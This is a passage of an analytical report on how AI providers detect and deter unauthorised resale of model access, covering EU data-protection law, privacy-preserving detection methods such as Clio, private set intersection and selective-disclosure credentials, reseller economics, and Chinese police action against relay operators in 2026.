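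| Payment records | Linking accounts, comparing countries | Card fraud until the bank replaces the card | Fraud prevention is a recognised interest |
| Network addresses | Country rules, proxy checks | Shows rough location and movements | Personal data if the provider can link them to a customer |
| Device details | Counting devices, linking accounts | Lets others recognise the device elsewhere | Reading them from the device may need consent |
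| Counts, timing and billing totals | Constant use, synchronised accounts | Shows working hours and habits | Still personal data, but the easiest to justify |

The order is a judgement, and it would differ for some people. To someone whose government punishes the use of foreign services, a log of network addresses could be more dangerous than a stolen card. Prompt text ranks high because people reveal so much in it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues found in *Clio* (2024) that about 10 per cent of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations with Claude contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

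### The Discord breach

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers had stolen data about people who had contacted its support or safety staff. The company told The Record that about 70,000 of them may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The hackers circulated other numbers, which Discord called false and part of an extortion attempt. According to Fortune (2026), Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA.

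The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. An AI provider could easily build up a similar collection by asking wrongly flagged customers to send a passport or visa to its support desk. Those customers would then face a risk only because the provider made a mistake.

### Legal grounds for detection

The GDPR covers providers that serve people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. For detection, providers mostly rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a provider must have a real and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the customer's own interests don't outweigh it.

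The GDPR's preamble accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary. Detecting stolen cards and hijacked keys fits this well. Country and ownership rules are a less clear case, because enforcing them protects a company's policy and may not prevent a financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful, so enforcing a contract probably does too. A US provider can't use American sanctions law as its legal basis, because the GDPR's "legal obligation" ground covers only duties under EU or member-state law.

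Necessity is likely to be the hardest test to meet. If session counts and billing records would identify a pool, the provider does not need to search everyone's prompts. It could begin with counts, then examine prompt text only in accounts that look suspicious, and ask for documents only when they would change its decision.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company as the data processor for its API, which under EU law means it handles the data on the customer's behalf. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

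Providers also have to tell people which data they use and why, though they needn't publish their thresholds. Claude Code would have given users much better notice with a sentence such as "We use your device's time zone to detect unauthorised resale" than it did with its hidden marker. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent to read information from someone's device unless the service they asked for strictly needs it.

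That law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their version would waive consent where it is necessary for the security of the user's device, among other cases. A check for resellers protects the provider more than the device, so it would probably fall outside that exemption. The European Parliament had not settled its position at the time, so the existing rules still apply.

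### Faces and automated decisions

Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data when software measures the face to confirm who someone is, as a selfie check normally does. The law then forbids the processing unless one of a few exceptions applies, and fraud prevention is not among them. A provider usually has to rely on explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, so the provider should offer an alternative, such as a video call with staff.

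The Omnibus would add an exception for identity verification. The EU's data protection authorities support this, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. According to Agence Europe, one Council draft allowed the exception only if people decide when and how their biometric data are used and the company has no technical means of reading the data in decrypted form. Face matching could meet those conditions if it ran on the customer's own phone, but not if it ran on the provider's server.

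Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Closing an account that someone needs for work could qualify. The provider may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the customer can demand that a person review the decision. A reviewer who approves every flag within seconds would not be a real safeguard. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. The digital rights network EDRi reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft dropped the change, which EDRi welcomed.

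In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such decisions can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A letter that mentions only "many signals" would probably not be a sufficient explanation.

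### Customers who are promised that prompts are not kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy access on condition that the provider does not store their prompts, which is called zero data retention (ZDR). Under Anthropic's older version, the company keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has returned the answer. Consumer plans don't qualify, so ZDR doesn't hinder detection of the split subscriptions that resellers favour. It does make detection harder on API accounts, including those of shell companies with proper contracts.

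A provider still has to bill a ZDR customer, and billing and timing records show quite a lot:

- **Sharing.** Many sessions at once, and activity at all hours.
- **Links between accounts.** Common payment details and sessions that start in the same minute.
- **Switching between accounts.** A request of 100,000 tokens with nothing in the cache may be a conversation that began under another account.
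- **Templates.** Thousands of prompts of almost the same length suggest that a program is filling in a form.

The provider can't tell from any of this whether the users are a company's staff or strangers, because it can't compare their languages and projects. It also has to look for a test-purchase marker as each request arrives, since it can't search old logs.

Anthropic holds cryptographic hashes of cached prompts in memory until the cache entry expires. Similar short-lived hashes could show that a conversation has moved between accounts within minutes. But customers accepted those hashes for caching, and using hashes to find resellers would be a new purpose that the provider has to disclose and justify.

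Anthropic narrowed its promise on data retention in June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Employees cannot read them by default, but approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers a compromise in which the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send alerts to the customer. This suits a company whose key has been stolen, but if the customer is the reseller, the reseller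 receives the alerts.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that also gives OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, but not the content, so OpenAI can act against a dishonest customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public, so outsiders could not check the privacy claim. Neither company's announcement mentions resale.

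A false positive can reduce a customer's privacy even if the account stays open. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever its arrangement with the customer. If a hospital sent a million requests and the systems wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them (a hypothetical rate), Anthropic could keep 1,000 confidential exchanges.

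### Clio and grouped conversations

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, lets staff study usage without reading conversations:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and an automated check removes any that contain private information.

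Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations covering 20 topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On invented conversations about harmful topics, it assigned 84 per cent correctly. In the privacy test, a model acting as grader found private information in about 10 per cent of raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of summaries and none of the final descriptions. The grader gave the right answer on 98 per cent of a separate test set.

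These privacy results don't apply to enforcement. Anthropic's safety teams use a version without the minimum group sizes or the final check, and they can trace its results to accounts, which they need to do to find resellers. A pool of a few accounts could be too small to appear in the ordinary version. Using the safety version, Anthropic found several accounts with suspicious traffic and, after investigating, removed them for reselling Claude. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and at the time of the paper Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

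Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that Clio's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because its instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. A group labelled "coordinated resale" therefore justifies looking at the accounts but is not evidence against them.

Researchers disagree about how private the ordinary version of Clio is. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy by planting conversations in its data. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, the attack recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of invented medical chats, with almost no wrong answers among the confident ones. Anthropic considers such planting possible on the real system but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial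 College London the summaries it was going to publish, and they could not identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations, and it does leave that question open. For reseller detection, the risk is much smaller if the provider never publishes the summaries.

*Urania (2025)* instead offers a formal guarantee based on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. The noise would also tend to hide a small pool.

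### Keeping data for less time

Deleting data quickly limits what a thief can take. Suppose a provider checks 2,000 identity documents a day. If it deletes them after a week, a thief could take about 14,000. If it keeps them for a year, a thief could take 730,000. The provider can instead delete each document as soon as the check ends and keep only the result, the date and a code computed from the document number with a secret key. It can still use the code to tell whether the same document has verified another account.

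Keeping logs only briefly makes patterns that develop slowly harder to find and appeals harder to judge. If the provider deletes logs after 30 days, it can't properly re-examine a closure that the customer disputes on day 40. The provider could keep the evidence for closed accounts until the appeal deadline and delete other accounts' logs on schedule.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two providers may want to find the payment cards that both have linked to resale without revealing the rest of their lists. Exchanging hashes of the card numbers gives little protection, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number and look for matches. The first six or eight digits of a 16-digit number identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves at most a billion possible numbers for each issuer prefix.

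Private set intersection avoids this. In a simplified version, both providers convert cards to numbers in the same way, and each picks a secret exponent. Provider A's cards become 4 and 7, and its exponent is 2. Provider B's cards become 7 and 9, and its exponent is 3.

| Card | After its owner applies its secret | After the other provider applies its secret |
|---|---|---|
| A's 4 | 4² = 16 | 16³ = 4,096 |
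| A's 7 | 7² = 49 | 49³ = 117,649 |
| B's 7 | 7³ = 343 | 343² = 117,649 |
| B's 9 | 9³ = 729 | 729² = 531,441 |

The providers exchange only the numbers in the last two columns. Applying the two powers in either order gives the same result, so card 7 ends up as the same number on both sides. Provider A gets its own list back from B in the original order, sees that its second card matches, and learns nothing about B's other card. Anyone could undo this toy version by taking a square root. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large number, which makes the arithmetic impractical to undo without the secret.

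The method finds only exact matches, so it can't link two different cards from the same batch. A provider could also abuse it by adding all its ordinary customers' cards to its list to learn which ones its competitor suspects. The two providers therefore need to agree on what belongs on the lists and how long the lists may be.

The GDPR still applies to scrambled data. In draft guidelines of January 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treated coded data as personal if extra information held elsewhere could link it to someone. That September, the Court of Justice took a narrower view, holding that coded data might not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying people. Under either view, the result of a match is personal data, because provider A learns something about a customer it can identify.

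### Proving one fact

A provider that wants to know whether a customer lives in a supported country does not need the customer's name or passport number. A limited-disclosure credential can prove residence alone:

1. An issuer that the provider trusts, such as a government or bank, checks the person and lists facts about them.
2. It adds a random value to each fact, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes.
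3. The customer sends the provider the signed list, the country of residence and the random value that goes with it.
4. The provider hashes the country with its random value, finds the result in the list and checks the signature.

The random values stop the provider from guessing the other facts. The EU's 2024 law on digital identity wallets requires wallets to support this kind of selective disclosure.

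If the customer's name is hidden, one person could verify 200 accounts for a reseller without the provider noticing. To prevent this, the customer's phone can compute a code from a secret it holds and the provider's name. The code is always the same at one provider and different at every other, so each provider can limit accounts per person, but two providers can't use it to match their customers. They could still match customers by the signed list, which would be identical wherever the customer showed it, so issuers can supply a batch of single-use credentials instead.

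Like a selfie check, the credential doesn't show who uses the account afterwards. It also doesn't help people whose country has no suitable issuer, or companies that have to prove who owns them.

### Sharing indicators

Anthropic already shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, and US agencies want providers and cloud companies to share more. Useful indicators include relay domains, server addresses, prompt templates, email addresses and card details. A relay's domain reveals little about any individual, but a list of email addresses identifies customers, so a provider should share domains and server addresses first.

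Data sharing matters most with cloud companies. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company is the data processor and keeps any retained data in its own environment. If Anthropic asked the cloud company to search for a test-purchase marker, Anthropic would need only a yes or no answer, and the cloud company could close the account itself.

Under the GDPR, the sender and the recipient of personal data each need a legal basis, and the recipient normally has to tell the people concerned within a month, unless that would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, which could include a list of suspected card thieves. A request from a non-EU government is not by itself a legal basis.

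In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of cyber threats with each other or the government. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so it would cover stolen keys but not one subscription shared by 20 friends. The act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress at first renewed it only for short periods, so a company that relies on it should check that it is still in force.

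When providers share flags, they also spread mistakes. Suppose the odds that an account serves a relay start at 1 to 199, and a flag from one provider multiplies them by 20 (illustrative numbers). Provider A wrongly flags a university's gateway and tells provider B, which copies the flag. Provider C sees two flags and multiplies the odds by 400, which makes a relay seem about 67 per cent likely. If C knew that B had only copied A, it would multiply the odds by 20 and get about 9 per cent.

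Providers can limit this by passing on only what they found themselves, with the date, the type of evidence and an expiry date. Home proxy addresses should expire within days. When a provider corrects or erases personal data, the GDPR requires it to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Without this notice, a customer who wins an appeal at A could stay locked out at B and C.

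The provider that shared a mistaken flag may also owe the customer an explanation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit-scoring company was itself making automated decisions when lenders relied heavily on its scores. By the same reasoning, a provider could be responsible under Article 22 when others automatically close accounts because of its list.

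## How resellers adapt and how to measure success

A provider can identify a relay's accounts correctly, close them fairly and still find the relay selling access the next day. To judge whether detection works, the provider has to know how much each closure costs the reseller.

### How the trade recovers

Operators usually replace a closed account within a day, and they use so many hosts and cloud companies for their servers and requests that no single closure removes much of their capacity. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an informal network that adapts to legal, market and security changes. An operator who loses one supplier can turn to another.

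Some operators change what they sell. The Chinese news magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) spoke to several under false names for *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). One has moved from text models to video and image tools for makers of short dramas and games. Another is building a platform with officially authorised models and expects to charge more than rivals who rely on free credit.

A provider can badly hurt individual relays without ending the trade. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), a blog post that gives no source for its figures, reports that one of the largest relays lost 60 to 80 per cent of its monthly revenue after January 2026, when Anthropic began checking that requests on its subscriptions came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. The post called the resale of split subscriptions "effectively dead". But in June an operator told 中国新闻周刊 that he had shared one account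 among dozens of people in a day. In September, most of the first relays that Team Cymru confirmed ran software made for splitting subscriptions.

脑极体 (2026) writes in *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a column on the Chinese site 钛媒体, that after a relay closes, some users return to official channels and others look for another relay. Many small sites last one to three months, then reopen under a new domain.

### When an account pays for itself

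Let *c* be what a reseller pays for an account, including any subscription, and *r* what the account earns each day after running costs. The account has to survive this long to pay for itself:

break-even time = c / r

If an account costs a reseller $230 (*c*) and earns $40 a day (*r*), the reseller breaks even after 5.75 days. If a new identity check raises the cost to $400, breaking even takes 10 days. These numbers, and those in the next table, are illustrative. The table shows the reseller's profit per account, which is *r* times the number of days the account survives, minus *c*.

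| Provider closes the account after | Account costs $230 | Account costs $400 | Stolen account, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $330 | $160 | $555 |
| 8 days | $90 | −$80 | $315 |
| 4 days | −$70 | −$240 | $155 |

Suppose the provider starts in the top left cell. Closing accounts after eight days leaves the reseller a profit of $90 per account, and raising the cost to $400 leaves $160, so neither change alone stops the business. Making both changes turns the profit into a loss of $80.

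Identity checks at sign-up do nothing about the stolen accounts in the last column. A thief who spends $5 on an account recovers the money in three hours, so only fast detection, spending caps and short-lived credentials help. A relay that buys stolen access may pay more, as the blog post puts the price of a stolen administrator login for Amazon's cloud at $500 to $5,000. But if the relay sold Sysdig's estimated $46,000 of stolen usage a day at a tenth of the official price, it would recover even $5,000 in just over a day.

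The survival time in this model is an average that has to include the accounts the provider misses. If the provider closes 90 per cent of a pool's accounts after two days but overlooks the rest for 90 days, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 90, or 10.8 days. The pool then makes money even at $400 an account, although the provider catches most of its accounts quickly.

The blog post also has the only public figures for a real business of this kind. Five strangers pay $55 each to share a $200 subscription, which brings in $275 a month, or about $9 a day. A replacement account costs $7 to $20. If it also needs a new subscription, it has to last about 23 or 24 days to break even. The post gives a typical life of one to three months, so cutting the average to 20 days would make this arrangement lose money. The operator could add more buyers to each account, but that would create more signs of sharing.

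An operator can also raise the price. Suppose the $40 a day in the first example is a tenth of the official price, so that each account supplies $400 of usage a day. The lowest price the relay can charge without losing money, as a share of the official one, is:

lowest price = c / (days survived × 400)

A relay's minimum price is about 4 per cent of the official price if accounts cost $230 and last 14 days, and 12.5 per cent if they cost $400 and last eight days. More expensive accounts and faster detection each raise the minimum by about three quarters, and together they triple it. But a relay that used to charge 10 per cent could now charge 15, and its customers would still save 85 per cent. The provider would have to close $400 accounts after one day to raise the minimum to the official price. Some people in unsupported regions might pay more than the official price, because they can't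 buy at that price themselves.

The provider can also lower each account's usage limit. Halving the limit halves what the reseller earns and doubles the first break-even time to 11.5 days, but it restricts honest customers who use their whole allowance.

### Why ban counts mislead

Anthropic banned more than 16 times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Even if all of those accounts had belonged to resellers, the increase would not show that Anthropic was reducing resale. A relay that needs 200 working accounts, each lasting 20 days, loses ten a day. If better detection means each account lasts only ten days, the relay loses 20 a day while serving the same customers. Bans also double if resale doubles and detection stays the same. They fall whether sign-up checks keep resellers out or resellers learn to avoid detection.

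Four other measures are more informative:

| Measure | Sign of success | Who can measure it | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay price as a share of the official price | Rises | Anyone | Good, though mostly snapshots |
| Average life of a relay's accounts | Falls | The provider | One unsourced estimate |
| Share of test purchases that reach the genuine model | Falls | The provider; researchers in part | A few one-off studies |
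| Time before a relay works again after closures | Lengthens | The provider, through test purchases | Anecdotes of hours to a day |

**Price.** Lenhard's tracking and the trade's own price-comparison sites already supply some figures. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compares what 20 relay services charge for text sent to and received from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Repeating the same comparison every month would show whether access was getting more expensive. The study included only services with English-language sites that accepted cards or PayPal and required a first deposit of no more than $15, so it leaves out much of the Chinese market.

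Advertised prices also need correcting for cheating. 脑极体 writes that relays can record 10,000 tokens as 20,000 or 30,000. Suppose a relay advertises 10 per cent of the official price, doubles the token count and sends 40 per cent of requests to a cheap substitute. A customer then pays 0.10 × 2 / 0.6, or about 33 per cent of the official price, for each genuine answer. If relays respond to enforcement by cheating more, the advertised price will not change.

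Relay prices can also change for reasons unrelated to enforcement. DeepSeek has permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 per cent, according to 中国新闻周刊. If customers leave relays for cheaper Chinese models, relay prices may fall even if accounts have become harder to get. A provider should therefore look at price and traffic together. Rising prices with falling traffic suggest a shortage of accounts, while a fall in both suggests customers have lost interest.

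**Account life.** A provider knows how long an account lasted only if it found the account, so its records leave out the ones that survive longest. To correct for this, it can leave open a random sample of the accounts exposed by test purchases and time how long its ordinary detection takes to find them. The resulting average includes accounts that ordinary detection misses. The sample should be small because these accounts keep serving the relay in the meantime.

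**Test purchases.** A provider could buy access from 100 relays each month and count a purchase as successful only if the genuine model answers. A fall from 80 successes to 65 would probably be real, but a fall to 75 could easily be chance. The provider should choose new relays from the public rankings each time, because a fixed list shrinks as relays close for ordinary reasons, as four of the 17 relays studied by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did. Relays that recognise the testers can also refuse them, which would make the provider's enforcement look more effective than it is.

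**Time to return.** After closing a relay's whole pool of accounts on one day, the provider can measure how long the relay takes to work again by continuing to buy from it. A relay with spare accounts may be back within minutes, and recovery takes longer only if the provider also finds those spares.

Testing a new check on a random half of sign-ups, normally the best way to learn its effect, works badly here because a merchant who registers accounts in bulk can keep the ones that escaped the check.

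### Chinese police action in 2026

Chinese police can detain relay operators, which providers can't do. On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about relays, as CCTV News (2026) reported in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*. The ministry warned that some relays sell users' data, swap models, plant malicious code on users' devices, or send data abroad without the required security assessment. It was concerned with Chinese users and data, so its interests only partly overlap with Anthropic's.

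The best-sourced case began before the warning. 中国新闻周刊 reports that police in Shanghai detained a relay operator known online as Guapi (瓜皮) for 37 days. In May he posted that they had held him for illegally obtaining access to models, that he was out on bail, and that he expected to be convicted. He had handed over his proceeds, still had a fine to pay and could not refund his customers. Another operator told the magazine that he then saw other operators hurriedly close relays they had run for months. His suppliers began to refuse resellers without an internet business licence, which requires, among other things, a company with at least 1 million RMB of registered capital.

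Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer quoted in the same report, said that bypassing a foreign platform's technical protections could count as intruding into a computer system. An operator with monthly sales of 500,000 RMB and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison. She added that there is no fully compliant way to resell Claude or GPT in mainland China, so a licence would not solve the problem.

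The evidence for police action in Hangzhou that summer is weaker. *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (The Epoch Times, 2026) relies on circulated screenshots, social media comments and interviews, some under false names, and the newspaper strongly opposes the Chinese government. In one screenshot, an operator tells customers that Hangzhou police have summoned and disciplined him and ordered unlicensed relays to close by a deadline. A platform in Chongqing cut off foreign models on 31 July but gave an expired supplier contract as the reason. Users commented that police summoned operators once their sites became popular and that mostly small sites still worked.

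The crackdown's effect on supply is hard to judge. 脑极体 cites a rough estimate by people in the trade that 60 to 70 per cent of the relays that could be found online disappeared within three months of May, but many would have disappeared anyway. The same column reports that an unnamed security team revisited a group of relays after half a year and found more than 70 per cent of the domains dead. If sites close at a steady rate and 30 per cent remain after six months, about 45 per cent would vanish in any three months (1 − √0.3), and the crackdown would account for the other 15 to 25 points. The team's half-year may have included the crackdown, which would make the normal rate lower and the crackdown's share larger. But if the average site lasts only three months, about 63 per cent would vanish in that time without any police action.

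The trade was still large in the autumn. In September Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relay servers, according to Markovic, although nobody had made the same count in spring. In October IANS passed on a report that the market had expanded rapidly, and 안 put the usual price at a tenth of the official one. Operators interviewed in June had quoted 3 to 10 per cent. These prices come from different sellers, so they can't show whether prices rose slightly, but they do rule out a general shortage severe enough to bring prices near the official level.

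中国新闻周刊 puts the cost of starting a relay at 2,000 to 5,000 RMB, or roughly $300 to $700, so losing a site is a small loss. Prison is a more serious threat, but it mainly affects operators who live in China. It also falls most heavily on popular relays, which are the ones a provider can most easily find and test.

### Where the users go

Enforcement can leave users worse off without ending their access. When a developer in Shanghai uses her own Claude account through a VPN, only Anthropic sees her prompts. If Anthropic closes the account and she turns to a relay, the relay's operator can read everything she sends and may sell it.

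A relay may also tamper with the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested 28 paid and 400 free relays, according to the blog post. One paid relay (4 per cent) and eight free ones (2 per cent) inserted malicious code into their answers. These numbers are too small to show whether paying protects customers. A coding agent can run such code without anyone reading it. In 401 of the 440 agent sessions that the researchers recorded, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

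Higher prices would drive away students and individual researchers first. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that official prices are set for companies and can be prohibitive for both groups. A laboratory that wants training data can absorb a large increase.

Providers may also lose sight of dangerous use. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation that had misused Claude. Anthropic could detect the operation because it used Claude. Had the same people run a downloadable model on their own computers, no provider would have seen their prompts. But the operation benefited from Claude until Anthropic stopped it, so keeping such users in order to watch them also helps them.

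Relays already remove much of this visibility by mixing their customers' requests, so a provider loses less visibility by closing a relay's accounts than by closing the account of someone it can identify. Before closing a relay's accounts, the provider can search their conversations for serious misuse and keep the evidence.

### Slowing large-scale extraction

The case for enforcement is stronger when the aim is to slow distillation, because distillation requires many queries. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask a model and how often. A provider can therefore slow a laboratory's distillation even if individual programmers in Shanghai still find working relays.

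Money alone will not stop a large company. The almost 25,000 accounts in the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would cost about $5.75 million at $230 each, and about $10 million at $400, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford. The supply of accounts may be a tighter limit. The number working at any time is:

pool size = new accounts per day × average days each survives

Suppose a laboratory can get 500 new accounts a day and sends about 26 exchanges a day through each, as in that campaign. If accounts last 30 days, it has 15,000 active at a time and needs 74 days to collect the same 28.8 million exchanges. If they last six days, it has 3,000 and needs about a year. That delay matters if laboratories want the newest model, as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests they do. The laboratory could avoid the delay by sending five times as many exchanges through each account,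 but each account would stand out more.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. A provider can aim more modestly to delay it, and can measure success by counting the coordinated, templated exchanges that get through in the first 90 days after a model's release. That count would miss conversations that a laboratory buys from relays. Total relay traffic is a better measure for those, and the price of relayed access matters here too because low prices attract the relays' customers.
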